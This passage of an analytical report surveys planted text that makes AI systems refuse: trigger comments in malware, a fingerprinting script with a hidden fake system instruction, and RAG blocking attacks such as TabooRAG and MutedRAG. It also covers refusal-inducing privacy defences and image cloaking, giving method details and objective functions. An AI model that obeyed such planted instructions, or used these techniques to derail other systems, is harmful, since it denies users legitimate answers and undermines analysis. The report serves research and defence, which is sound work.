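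The script also contained a long run of invisible characters. Veritas decoded them and found a fake system instruction to help with cyberattacks, tax evasion, biological weapons and drugs. Veritas thought the references to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests that followed were aimed at Chinese models. Another part of the script mentioned Taiwanese independence and Tiananmen in ordinary Chinese.

GLM-5.3 is a Chinese model, and none of this stopped it. It may never have recognised the hidden references, since it would have had to decode the characters first. It isn't clear whether the ordinary Chinese text was readable before the script was untangled. A single success also doesn't disprove the forum's advice about Chinese politics, because a model might untangle code that mentions a subject it would refuse to discuss.

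Veritas described part of the script as seemingly malicious. If a particular setting was on and the script was running outside a browser, this part would read files that often contain passwords and try to download a program. But it does nothing with the files' contents, and the download address belongs to a range reserved for private networks. This part may also have been bait, meant to set off safeguards against hacking.

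Nobody has confirmed who wrote the script or why. The domain shows where websites were getting it, but Servicepipe could have written it, bought it or adapted someone else's work. If veritas is right about the purpose, the script's author wanted to keep AI systems from explaining how it worked, which makes it closer to private use of refusal triggers than the Hades files are.

The table lists the results that researchers and users reported for both cases.

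| System | File | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, by every route tried | Shai-Hulud sample | Blocked | Cohen |
| Gemini, developer interface | Shai-Hulud sample | Blocked | Cohen |
| Gemini, chatbot | Shai-Hulud sample | Identified the malware | Cohen |
| ChatGPT | Shai-Hulud sample | Identified the malware | Cohen |
| DeepSeek | Shai-Hulud sample | Identified the malware | Cohen |
| Qwen, run locally | Shai-Hulud sample | Identified the malware | Cohen |
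| Claude Fable, chatbot | Hades file | Chat paused | Tom's Hardware |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fingerprinting script | Refused | veritas |
| GLM-5.3 | Fingerprinting script | Untangled the code | veritas |

OpenAI's ChatGPT read the malware in June, but its GPT-6 Astra refused the script in October. OpenAI may have made its safeguards stricter in between, but the files and requests also differed. Cohen asked for an analysis of a suspicious file, whereas veritas wanted readable code.

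### A refusal is not a clean result

Security researchers disagree about whether AI companies or the people who build scanners should fix this problem. One side says broad refusals let attackers create blind spots. Cohen warns that a company can spend a year making its model more cautious and end up giving attackers "a more reliable off switch". In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models are slowing down security teams as they respond to attacks, while attackers face no such limits. Bianco argues in a second article, *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, that defenders should be able to customise the guardrails on the models they use.

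Others blame scanners that rely too much on one model. Socket calls the planted comment a trick against "naive LLM-first triage", in which a language model makes the first decision about a file, and notes that conventional detection methods still work. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for AI, similarly argues that AI analysis needs support from other layers, such as running a file in isolation and watching what it does. He says some of these layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model.

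Cohen also tells scanner builders that a refusal must not count as a pass. If the model won't examine a file, the scanner has no result and should send the file to a conventional analysis tool, an isolated test environment or a person. Some warning signs in the Shai-Hulud sample could be detected without AI. For example, the package was supposed to contain only descriptions of data types, yet it ran a program as soon as someone installed it.

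An invented example shows how much this rule can matter. Suppose a scanner uses a model to check 10,000 packages, 20 of which are malicious, and 10 of the malicious ones contain a trigger that always makes the model refuse. The model also refuses 50 harmless packages. If the scanner counts refusals as passes, 10 malicious packages get through. If it sends all 60 refused packages for another check, the second check covers only 0.6% of the packages but includes half of the malicious ones. One in six of the refused packages is malicious, compared with one in 500 overall.

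A refusal can therefore be a useful warning. Cohen and Fetterman both recommend treating text aimed at an AI analyst as evidence about the file. Fetterman adds that such text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language. He also reports that even the best techniques succeeded in only about 35% of test runs. The invisible characters in the fingerprinting script don't fit the claim about plain language well, although a scanner can easily search for characters that don't belong in a program. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* applies a related idea to searching for security flaws, where a guardrail's reaction can point defenders to a problem.

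The rule fixes the most dangerous mistake, but it doesn't restore the analysis that the classifier blocked. Someone still has to do that analysis another way, and an attacker can force this extra work by adding a comment. ESET expects that attackers could also push AI agents into steps that require human approval, to cause delays. The complaint about broad refusals is therefore still reasonable even when a scanner handles them correctly. But broad refusals are a weaker explanation for malware getting through, because a scanner that reports a refusal as "nothing found" would make the same mistake if the model timed out.

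### The same method on a private website

A malware author needs a scanner to let the file through after the model refuses. A website owner only needs the model to refuse, so the planted text can still work when a scanner handles refusals correctly. A reader can get around it by trying another model. Veritas got past the planted text by giving the same prompt to GLM-5.3.

Forbidden-topic text can affect systems from several companies. In these cases it stopped Claude, Gemini through its developer interface, and probably GPT-6 Astra, whereas Anthropic's string could stop only Claude. Forbidden-topic text is also harder to disable, because Anthropic could make Claude ignore a single fixed string, but a company can't make its systems ignore every passage about biological weapons without weakening a safeguard it wants to keep. The company can still train its systems to distinguish a request from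 a page that happens to contain one.

A trigger is harder to remove from an ordinary web page than from code comments. A scanner can delete a program's comments because the computer ignores them anyway, but no equally simple rule separates a visible planted paragraph from the rest of an article. But human visitors will also see the paragraph, and they may be alarmed by a sudden passage about nerve gas. The owner of a code repository could give functions alarming names, as the fingerprinting script does, though everyone working on the project would have to use them.

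Planted text can also make harmless code look suspicious. A scanner that follows Cohen's and Fetterman's advice will treat text designed to manipulate an AI as a warning sign, whatever the developer's reasons for including it. In the invented example, suppose the developers of another 450 harmless packages planted working triggers to keep AI away. The model would then refuse 510 packages, of which only about one in fifty would be malicious. Security teams would have more files to check, and each refusal would be weaker evidence that a package is malicious.

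In these tests, the researchers asked AI systems to examine malware or untangle deliberately confusing code, not to read ordinary web pages. Both tasks resemble the hacking that safety classifiers are meant to detect, so a system that refused those files might still summarise a recipe with the same planted paragraph above it.

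## Experiments with documents that make a model refuse

Researchers have tested planted text on more ordinary tasks. They added one document to a RAG system's collection, then asked the system a harmless question, such as who wrote a pop song. They call a refusal caused by the document "blocking" and study it as an attack that might be used, for example, by a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries.

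In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a blocking method called TabooRAG on nine models. It blocked about two-thirds of answers on average, while two earlier methods had lost most of their effect on the newer models.

### How the experiments count a block

A RAG system's retriever, the part that finds documents, converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. In the main TabooRAG tests, it picked five documents and gave them to the model along with the question.

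Li and colleagues count a block only if two things happen:

d ∈ R(q, K ∪ {d}) and G(q, R) ∈ refusals

Here q is the question, K is the original collection and d is the planted document. R is the set of documents the retriever picks, and G is the model's answer. The planted document works only if the retriever picks it and the model then refuses.

The researchers first asked each question without the planted document and dropped any that the model couldn't answer. Without this step, GPT-5.2's block rate on one set of questions would have been 87.0% instead of 76.3%.

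They also counted "I don't know" as a refusal, because the system's instructions told the model to say that when it found no answer. This could have inflated the results by including cases where the model simply lacked information. To check, they repeated the questions behind 212 such replies without that instruction, and the model explicitly refused in 206 cases.

The questions came from three public sets, 200 from each. NQ and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one article. MS-MARCO uses web pages collected by Bing, Microsoft's search engine. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risky subject.

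### Jamming and MutedRAG

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced Jamming, a method that starts with a meaningless string and replaces one fragment at a time, keeping whichever change brings the system's answer closest to a refusal. In tests on six open models, Jamming blocked 28% to 73% of questions, depending on the model and the set-up.

Producing one jamming document took thousands of trial queries, and the result was gibberish that a simple check for unnatural text could detect. The documents also worked poorly on systems they weren't made for, blocking at most 19% of questions when Shafran and colleagues tried them on other open models. Rewording the question cut the success rate to 16% or less, even though the retriever usually still picked the document.

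*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler attack, MutedRAG. The planted document contains an instruction to ignore the user's question and answer a harmful request instead, which a safety-trained model should refuse. The attack blocked 79.3% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-4 and 94.7% on GPT-3.5. On NQ, it blocked 25.4% and 68.6%, respectively.

One MutedRAG document could sometimes block several questions. In a version that used knowledge of the retriever, 785 documents reached 3,724 HotpotQA questions, or nearly five per document. On the other two datasets, each document reached about one question or fewer before Suo and colleagues tuned the text further.

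Li and colleagues reran both methods on newer models. On NQ, MutedRAG blocked 74.8% of questions on Llama-3-8B but only 5.6% on GPT-5.2. Model size doesn't explain the drop, since MutedRAG blocked 8.7% on Ministral-3-8B, a newer model about as small as Llama-3-8B. The share blocked by Jamming fell from 63.7% on Llama-3-8B to 21.5% on GPT-5.2, although the researchers had optimised its documents directly against each model.

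Suo and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4 and Gemini were harder to block than most other models they tested. They suggested that these models paid more attention to the user's question and less to the planted text. That would also explain why MutedRAG kept getting weaker, because it depends on the model abandoning the question.

Planted instructions can still work when they relate to the user's question. WDoS, another method in the comparison, combines a safety warning about the question with an instruction to refuse. On HotpotQA, it blocked between 82.4% and 99.0% of questions on each of the nine models. *DenialRAG* (2026) reports that direct planted instructions succeeded 91–99% of the time on GPT-5.2, though success there apparently meant that the model gave a planted answer, not that it refused. GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't generally ignore instructions in documents.

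However, a filter can easily find instructions. Li and colleagues screened new documents with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects prompt injection. With the filter on, MutedRAG's rate on GPT-5.2 fell to 0.0% on NQ, and WDoS's fell from 87.7% to 0.0% on HotpotQA.

### TabooRAG's results

In TabooRAG, a language model writes a document that makes answering a particular question seem dangerous, discriminatory or unlawful. The document contains no instructions to the model that reads it. TabooRAG tests the document on a stand-in RAG system and revises it until that system refuses to answer, then adds it to the real target, which it has never queried. In the main tests, GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the model in the stand-in system.

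The table shows the share of questions that TabooRAG blocked. The first figure in each cell is without the Prompt-Guard filter and the second is with it.

| Model | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6% / 60.5% | 53.0% / 52.9% | 61.3% / 60.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6% / 66.1% | 50.3% / 49.7% | 62.4% / 50.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8% / 62.0% | 53.3% / 52.6% | 68.3% / 63.5% |
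| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% / 62.3% | 46.0% / 45.2% | 64.5% / 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% / 62.8% | 56.4% / 55.7% | 80.0% / 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3% / 67.0% | 65.5% / 64.1% | 77.6% / 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% / 80.7% | 65.0% / 63.8% | 86.3% / 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% / 60.0% | 59.6% / 58.9% | 61.1% / 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% / 73.1% | 68.5% / 67.8% | 94.5% / 76.0% |

The filter lowered TabooRAG's average from 66.2% to 62.1% and Jamming's from 30.4% to 7.2%. TabooRAG did best in 17 of the 27 combinations of model and question set without the filter, and in all 27 with it.

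A low block rate can mean that the retriever missed the document or that the model read it and answered anyway. Dividing the block rate by the share of documents retrieved separates the two. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on NQ, without the filter:

| Method | Document retrieved | Question blocked | Refusals among retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 96.3% | 21.5% | 22% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% | 5.6% | 6% |
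| WDoS | 36.1% | 25.0% | 69% |
| TabooRAG | 82.4% | 76.3% | 93% |

The retriever passed nearly all the MutedRAG documents to GPT-5.2, but they did not make it refuse. WDoS documents usually caused a refusal when retrieved, but the retriever seldom picked them. TabooRAG did well at both retrieval and refusal, and most of its failures on GPT-5.2 came from documents that the retriever missed.

### Alignment homogeneity

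TabooRAG's documents often worked on models that the program had not been run against. Those written against Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of NQ questions on GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Across all pairings of different models, the blocking rate ranged from 42.3% to 85.2%, compared with Jamming's maximum of 19% between open models.

Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call alignment homogeneity. Companies train their models separately but teach them to refuse similar requests, such as those to help cause physical harm, spread prejudice or break the law. A document that makes a question appear to fall into one of these categories may therefore stop several companies' models from answering it.

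If this is right, the same documents should tend to succeed or fail across models. The researchers tested this on 200 questions that all nine models could answer without a planted document. For each question, they counted how many models its document blocked. If the models' results were independent, the variance of this count would be the sum of p(1 − p) over the nine models, where p is each model's overall block rate. The actual variance was 3.2 times as large, so blocks were concentrated on some questions much more than chance would produce.

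A model was also more likely to refuse a question if other developers' models had refused it. Given one randomly chosen question that the model refused and one that it answered, the other models' results would correctly identify the refused one about 80% of the time. Predictions based only on the words in the questions and documents did no better than chance within a single model and question set.

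Agreement between individual pairs of models was modest, though, averaging 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared refusal categories could explain this agreement, but some documents may also be more convincing than others, and models may share a tendency to believe official-sounding notices.

To look for a more direct sign of safety training, the researchers examined the internal activity of five open models. They found the direction in which this activity differs between refused and answered requests, and measured how far each kind of planted text shifted the activity in that direction. TabooRAG's documents pushed all five models towards refusal. The older methods also did this on Llama-3-8B, but increasingly failed on the more capable models. This fits the researchers' explanation, although any text that reliably causes refusals might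 have a similar effect.

More cautious models may be easier to block. Shafran and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B, the easiest model to jam, also ranked as the most trustworthy on the safety benchmark DecodingTrust. They could compare only three models this way, and other benchmarks showed no consistent pattern. In the TabooRAG tests, instructions that stressed safety raised Llama-3-8B's block rate on NQ from 61.6% to 81.0%, but lowered Qwen3.5-35B's from 69.3% to 56.8%.

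The nine models did not include Claude or Gemini, and the researchers built their own RAG systems instead of testing companies' finished assistants. Finished assistants can behave differently even when they use the same model, as Gemini did in JFrog's malware tests.

### Defences against TabooRAG

Li and colleagues tried six defences with GPT-5.2, and none worked well on all three question sets. Rewording the user's question lowered the block rate on MS-MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but barely changed it on NQ or HotpotQA. A classifier trained to detect fake news lowered the rate to 53.7% on NQ and 76.9% on HotpotQA but made almost no difference on MS-MARCO.

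They also had a second model check whether the retrieved documents justified each refusal. This hardly helped, because the checker read the same planted document, which contained a plausible reason to refuse. Running Prompt-Guard on every retrieved passage slightly raised the block rate on two of the sets. The researchers think such filters can remove genuine passages and leave the planted one, so the model has less to answer from.

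Better evidence didn't solve the problem either. In one test on NQ, GPT-5.2 received all the documents known to contain the answer and still refused 77.8% of the time, so a lack of information can't explain those refusals.

### What carries over to someone's own page

In the TabooRAG experiments, the attacker knows the question and builds a document around it. This helps the retriever find the document and gives the model a specific reason to refuse. Someone protecting a web page usually doesn't know what people will ask. In Shafran and colleagues' Jamming experiments, the documents depended so heavily on the exact question that the retriever never picked them for any other question in the test. Shafran and colleagues left open whether a single document could block a whole class of questions.

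Some questions are easy to guess, however, because people who ask about a personal website will often mention its owner's name. *Phantom* (2024) tested refusals triggered by a word in the question instead of the full question. With "iphone" or "netflix" as the word, it blocked an average of 18 to 24 of 25 questions on four small models. But it relied on a planted command and on detailed knowledge of the target system that a website owner wouldn't have.

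A trigger on a long page may also fail to reach the model if the RAG system splits the page up. Suppose the system divides the page into eight passages, only one of which contains a trigger, and gives the model two of them. If every passage is equally likely to match the question, the trigger reaches the model 25% of the time. Even if the model then refused as often as GPT-5.2 did after reading a TabooRAG document, the trigger would block only about 23% of readings. The owner could repeat the trigger in every passage, but human visitors would have to read it eight times.

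TabooRAG's documents also contain invented facts, such as investigations that never happened. An owner who copied the method would have to publish false and alarming claims on their own page.

An honest statement that the material is private would be more natural, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes BadRAG, an earlier method whose text was meant to trigger a model's safety training. Shafran and colleagues tried handwritten text of this kind that declared the surrounding material private. They found it "completely ineffective" when the collection contained only one such document.

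*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from their company's files. In the test scenario, a saleswoman wrote a false sales report and marked it confidential. When a director asked about sales, Copilot replied that its security policy prevented it from answering. It also did not use a colleague's genuine report on the same sales, although the director had access to it.

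Of these experiments, this one most resembles an owner marking their own document, and it shows how far the effect can spread. The false report also contained an instruction to disregard other documents, which may have contributed to Copilot's refusal. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report that confidentiality markings also worked without that instruction, but took longer to affect Copilot's answers.

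A page owner who only wants AI systems to leave their page alone has no reason to block answers from other people's pages, so the best result would be for the system to skip the page and answer from the remaining sources. The blocking experiments count that result as a failure because the user gets an answer, and count it as a success when the user gets no answer, even if the other four documents came from authors who were happy for AI systems to use them.

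The block rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a trigger protects a page. They would be more relevant when a user asks an assistant to summarise one particular page, since there are no other sources and the retriever doesn't have to choose the page from millions. But none of these experiments tested that situation.

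## Defences built to stop AI from profiling people

Someone profiling a person can give that person's posts directly to a model, so a planted trigger doesn't depend on a retriever choosing the right document. Since 2024, privacy researchers have tested defences for this situation. Some make the model refuse, while others distract it or lead it to a wrong answer. The defences often worked on the models they were designed for, but did much worse when an attacker used another model or first cleaned the text or image.

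### What a model can infer from someone's writing

In an attribute inference attack, a model guesses facts such as a writer's age, income or location from clues in their posts. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who mentioned being "a bloke in Montreal" in a comment about James Bond films. The model concluded, mainly from the word "bloke", that the writer was a man. GPT-4o guessed 71% of attributes correctly from synthetic comments and 79% from real Reddit posts.

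Models rarely refuse requests to profile people, because guessing someone's age from a comment doesn't resemble the harmful tasks they were trained to refuse. A planted trigger is meant to make them refuse.

A model can also work out who wrote something under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched accounts belonging to the same person across sites and online communities. At best, they found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of accuracy.

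### Data Defenses

In *Data Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Agnew, Jiang and colleagues (2024) assumed a capable attacker who collects text in bulk, gets around paywalls and ignores robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers which parts of a site not to access. The attacker can use any leading model, clean the text before giving it to the model and check the model's answers. The person defending their writing can change only their own text, which has to stay readable to people.

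The defence is a short passage inserted at a random point in the text. It is written as if the model had already dealt with the attacker's question. It includes an instruction to reply in another language and a harmless new question, such as how many adjectives the text contains. Line breaks and labels make the passage look like a new request. The defence mostly redirects the model, although the researchers also counted a failure to answer as a success.

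One model writes the passage, a second plays the attacker, and a third rates how far the attacker's answer is from the right one. The program keeps trying new passages until one scores at least 7 out of 10. This took less than a minute and cost under five cents per passage.

The main tests used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of 75 texts: synthetic Reddit profiles, Wikipedia biographies and news articles. On the Reddit profiles, the attacks failed nearly 100% of the time, even with most of the 11 countermeasures the researchers tried. But Llama had succeeded on only 10% of the undefended profiles, so the defence had few successful attacks to prevent. The news results are more convincing. GPT-4o answered 80% of questions correctly from undefended articles and fewer than 20% from defended ones under many of the countermeasures. No countermeasure raised its accuracy on defended articles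 above 50%.

The program also raised these results by keeping only passages that had already worked in a trial. Passages written against GPT-4o still stopped it about 75% of the time when the researchers moved them to new texts. Passages written against Llama stopped GPT-4o about half the time.

Yan and colleagues retested the method and found a much smaller effect. The method reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 65% on synthetic comments and from 79% to 77% on real posts. On the real posts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy didn't change, and GPT-3.5's rose from 66% to 73%.

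The two teams scored answers differently, which could explain part of the gap. The order of the prompt may also matter. Yan and colleagues put detailed instructions after the person's comments, which could have returned the model to its original task. Repeating the attacker's question was one of three countermeasures that noticeably weakened Agnew and colleagues' defence in their own tests on the Wikipedia biographies.

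### A suffix that makes a model refuse

Yan and colleagues designed their own defence, RPS, to cause a refusal. It adds a string to the end of someone's text so that the model starts its reply with words such as "I cannot". A program begins with a handwritten fragment, replaces a few pieces at random and keeps changes that increase this score:

J(s) = log p("I") + β × log p(refusal word, given "I")

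Here s is the added string, p is the probability the model gives a word, and β is a weight, set to 5. The refusal words include "cannot" and "apologize". The program first raises the probability of "I" alone to 80%, then that of the refusal word to 55%. It needs access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers ran this part only on open models.

They also tested two attackers who suspected a text contained a defence. One cut up to 64 characters from the end of the text, and the other asked GPT-4o to remove anything unusual before profiling. The table shows the share of attributes that each model guessed correctly on the synthetic comments.

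| Condition | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| Added string | 1.7% | 0% |
| Added string, attacker cuts the end | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| Added string, GPT-4o cleans the text | 23.6% | 33.9% |

A writer can avoid the first countermeasure by putting the string at the beginning or in the middle, where it worked about as well. Cleaning is harder to avoid because the string is largely random fragments, which a capable model can recognise as out of place. Cleaning restored about half of the attacker's original accuracy.

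Planted text that reads like ordinary prose may be harder to remove. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) tested planted instructions in personal profiles and found several known countermeasures insufficient. It argues that an attacker who detects planted text still can't tell which parts of the profile are genuine. However, Agnew and colleagues found that Prompt-Guard, the prompt injection filter from the TabooRAG tests, got past their more natural passages about 25% of the time. The filter also deleted some genuine text, which made the attacker's job harder.

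An attacker can still guess when the model refuses. Yan and colleagues calculated that guessing at random after each refusal would raise the attacker's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 0% to 13%.

### AutoGuard and agents that search for personal data

The profiling tests gave the model text that someone had already collected. An AI agent can also do the collecting, by searching a website for names and contact details. Lee and Park (2025), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent*, tried to stop such agents with a method called AutoGuard.

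AutoGuard puts a warning in a page's code, where human visitors can't see it. The warning presents an AI agent's task as unsafe or unauthorised, so that the agent's safety training makes it stop. Unlike planted text about weapons, the warning concerns what the agent is doing. One model writes the warning, another judges whether the agent stopped, and the first revises the warning after two failures.

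Lee and Park built imitation websites and told agents to collect members' personal data, write divisive replies to news stories or look for security weaknesses. They used one direct and ten disguised requests for each task, and repeated each request ten times. When GPT-4o was collecting personal data, AutoGuard stopped it in 89% of trials. A fake system instruction to refuse stopped it in 1%, and a handwritten legal warning in 6%.

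Results for newer models depended heavily on the task. The table shows how often AutoGuard stopped them.

| Agent | Personal data | Divisive replies | Security weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 98% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 14% | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent, direct requests only | 40% | 20% | 10% |

ChatGPT agent was a finished product, and its safeguards sometimes treated the warning as a prompt injection. It then paused for the user to decide whether to continue, so a user who wanted the personal data could let it proceed. The percentages are rough because Lee and Park ran only ten trials per task on this product, but the results suggest that better protection against prompt injection could make AutoGuard less effective.

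Lee and Park assumed that the person running the agent didn't know about the warning. Someone who did could delete hidden elements from the page before the model read it. Lee and Park acknowledge that hiding the warning in only one way is fragile, and recommend putting copies in several parts of the page. They tested agents that read text. An agent working only from screenshots would not receive the hidden warning. The warning would also be missing from the text if someone copied only what was visible on the page by hand.

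### Images that make a model refuse

Photo owners can change the picture itself instead of hiding text in the page's code, since that text won't follow every copy of the picture. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ImageProtector, which changes each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, a difference people can barely see.

The program starts with questions that someone might ask about the picture. It then adjusts the pixels, step by step, to make the model more likely to answer those questions with a chosen refusal sentence. If the owner can't predict the questions, another model writes 50 general ones. Protecting one picture this way took about 46 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 10 minutes when the owner knew the exact question.

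Protected pictures made six open models refuse 95% of the time when the owner knew the question and 86% of the time when the program used general questions. The models also refused most general knowledge questions unrelated to the picture. In longer conversations, the refusal rate for pictures protected with general questions fell from 88% to about 70%.

Adding a little random noise to protected pictures cut refusals from over 90% to almost zero, but the same treatment lowered the model's accuracy on unprotected pictures from 92% to about 80%. DiffPure, a program that uses an image generator to remove protective changes from pictures, had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues consider the lost accuracy a serious drawback for the attacker. But an attacker could first submit each picture unchanged and use noise or DiffPure only on those the model refused, so the loss would affect only protected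 pictures.

### Leaving out personal details without refusing everything

ImageProtector suits an owner who wants no AI analysis at all. It is less useful to someone who wants a blind friend's AI assistant to describe a photo without listing everyone's apparent race and weight. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these goals.

The PrivMark paper compares a model's internal activity when it describes a person's traits with its activity when it leaves them out. It makes the same comparison between answering and refusing direct questions about those traits. The two differences point in nearly unrelated directions, so a change designed to cause refusals won't necessarily keep personal details out of an ordinary description. PrivMark adjusts an image's pixels to push the model towards leaving out the traits, refusing the questions, or both.

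The table compares the versions of both methods designed to cause refusals. Ordinary questions came from a separate set of pictures altered in the same way.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions refused, original picture | 2.8% | 9.0% | 53.7% |
| Personal questions refused, ImageProtector | 76.5% | 96.6% | 64.0% |
| Personal questions refused, PrivMark | 72.7% | 56.7% | 85.7% |
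| Ordinary questions answered correctly, original picture | 62.3% | 63.1% | 60.6% |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly, ImageProtector | 32.5% | 31.4% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly, PrivMark | 58.1% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

PrivMark left pictures more usable for ordinary purposes than ImageProtector did, but it caused far fewer refusals on Qwen2.5-VL. A separate version designed for descriptions reduced mentions of personal traits by 60% to 86% on the same three models.

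Both methods did much worse on commercial models that the researchers couldn't inspect. Pictures that PrivMark prepared using Qwen2.5-VL reduced mentions of personal traits by 26% on GPT-4o, 35% on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random noise of the same strength reduced them by 13% on GPT-4o and 21% on Claude, so PrivMark's careful adjustment accounts for only part of the effect. These models were old by November 2026, and the results may not apply to their successors.

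Xing and colleagues report that PrivMark withstands the re-encoding that websites routinely apply to uploaded pictures. They leave open what happens when an attacker knows about the method and designs a countermeasure, and warn against presenting PrivMark to users as a guarantee of privacy.

### Hiding where someone took a photo

Several companies already train their models to refuse questions about a photo's location. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that two such models still produced over 1,000 tokens of reasoning (several hundred words) per query while refusing. Carefully written prompts could also get around the refusals. The paper therefore recommends changing the photo so that the model has less to reason from.

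Other researchers alter the clues that reveal an image's location. *GeoCloak* (2026) uses a model to find these clues, suggest small edits and check the result. *Not Where You Think* (2026) makes small edits intended to shift a model's guess to a different place. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) uses only subtle pixel changes, aimed at individual steps in a model's reasoning about location.

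Edits to a photo's content should survive screenshots better than ImageProtector's faint pixel pattern. If the owner has replaced the words on a street sign, a screenshot will contain the new words. But friends will also see the altered photo. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) proposes a way for authorised people to recover the original.

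### The case for resisting

Agnew and colleagues argue that writers need defences they can use alone, because governments act slowly and the companies that own the models have little reason to restrict profitable uses. The people with the least influence over either are also the most likely to be harmed. A defence in the text lets a writer refuse without a company's cooperation, which the researchers see as a practical way to make consent matter. They compare their work to Glaze and Nightshade, which artists use against image generators.

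They limit the argument to cases where there is a clear imbalance of power and people are trying to protect themselves. They also accept that people with "reprehensible views" can use the same methods.

The argument is strongest for someone's own posts. It applies less well to the Wikipedia biographies and news articles used in the tests. A biography usually has many authors, and the defence affects harmless readers who ask a model about the news as well as stalkers.

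### A profiler who chooses another model

A determined profiler can switch to a model that doesn't refuse, or read the posts without AI. Agnew and colleagues concede this and don't guarantee security. They compare their defence to paywalls and ad blockers, which still help many publishers and users even though people can get around them. They aim to "raise costs, register protest, delay, and provide temporary cover" while pressure for regulation builds.

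Refusal triggers may add little to a profiler's costs if few people use them. Suppose a profiler analyses posts by 100,000 people, and 2% of them have added a string that always makes the first model refuse. Sending their posts to a second model takes 2,000 more requests, an increase of 2%. Even if everyone used the string, a second model that ignored it would only double the number of requests.

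Shao and colleagues respond to the problem by focusing on open models, which are the cheapest for analysing pictures in bulk. An owner can prepare a picture against several of them at once. In a small test with three models, the refusal rates were 90%, 80% and 80%. ImageProtector also doesn't strictly depend on a model's safety training, because it could make a fixed answer other than a refusal more likely. It might therefore still work on a model with its safeguards removed, if the owner had prepared the picture against that model.

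For models that keep answering, Yan and colleagues adapt their text defence to push the model towards a particular wrong answer. This version reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 58% to 10%. A wrong answer doesn't show the profiler which posts to retry, but an advertiser or employer could believe the resulting false profile of the writer.

Their other approach, TRACE, rewrites the revealing words. In the James Bond comment, the "bloke in Montreal" became "a person in a city", and the model guessed that the author was a woman. Rewriting reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on synthetic comments from 71% to 27%, without needing access to GPT-4o's internal workings. A different model can't recover a clue that has been removed, but it may find clues that the rewriting missed. The writer also has to publish a vaguer comment.

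The comparison with ad blockers has another weakness. Developers can update an ad blocker when advertisers find a way around it, but a writer can't change a copy of a post that someone else has already saved. If a profiler's model refuses to process the copy, the profiler can keep it and try again when a new model comes out.

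## Cloaking, poisoning and crawler traps

Artists use the programs Glaze and Nightshade against image generators, and Agnew and colleagues compared their text defence to them. Both programs act on training, where planted refusal triggers have no effect, so they could affect a lot of copying that a trigger misses.

Cloaking misleads a model about a picture's style. Data poisoning alters data so that a model trained on it behaves worse, and crawler traps feed crawlers endless worthless pages. Researchers have shown that small amounts of poisoned data can have large effects on models they trained themselves. Nobody appears to have published a measured effect on an AI company's deployed model.

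### How Glaze hides an artist's style

Anyone can imitate a living artist's style by fine-tuning an open image generator on about 20 of the artist's works. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) timed this at 18 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Their program, also called Glaze, slightly changes each artwork before the artist posts it, so that a model fine-tuned on the posted copies learns a different style.

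Glaze first picks a target style that is clearly different from the artist's own. It then has an image generator repaint the artwork in that style while keeping the subject, so a harbour at dusk remains a harbour at dusk but now looks like a Van Gogh. Finally, it adjusts the pixels of the original until an image generator would represent it much like the repainted version. The last step looks for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

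‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α × max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

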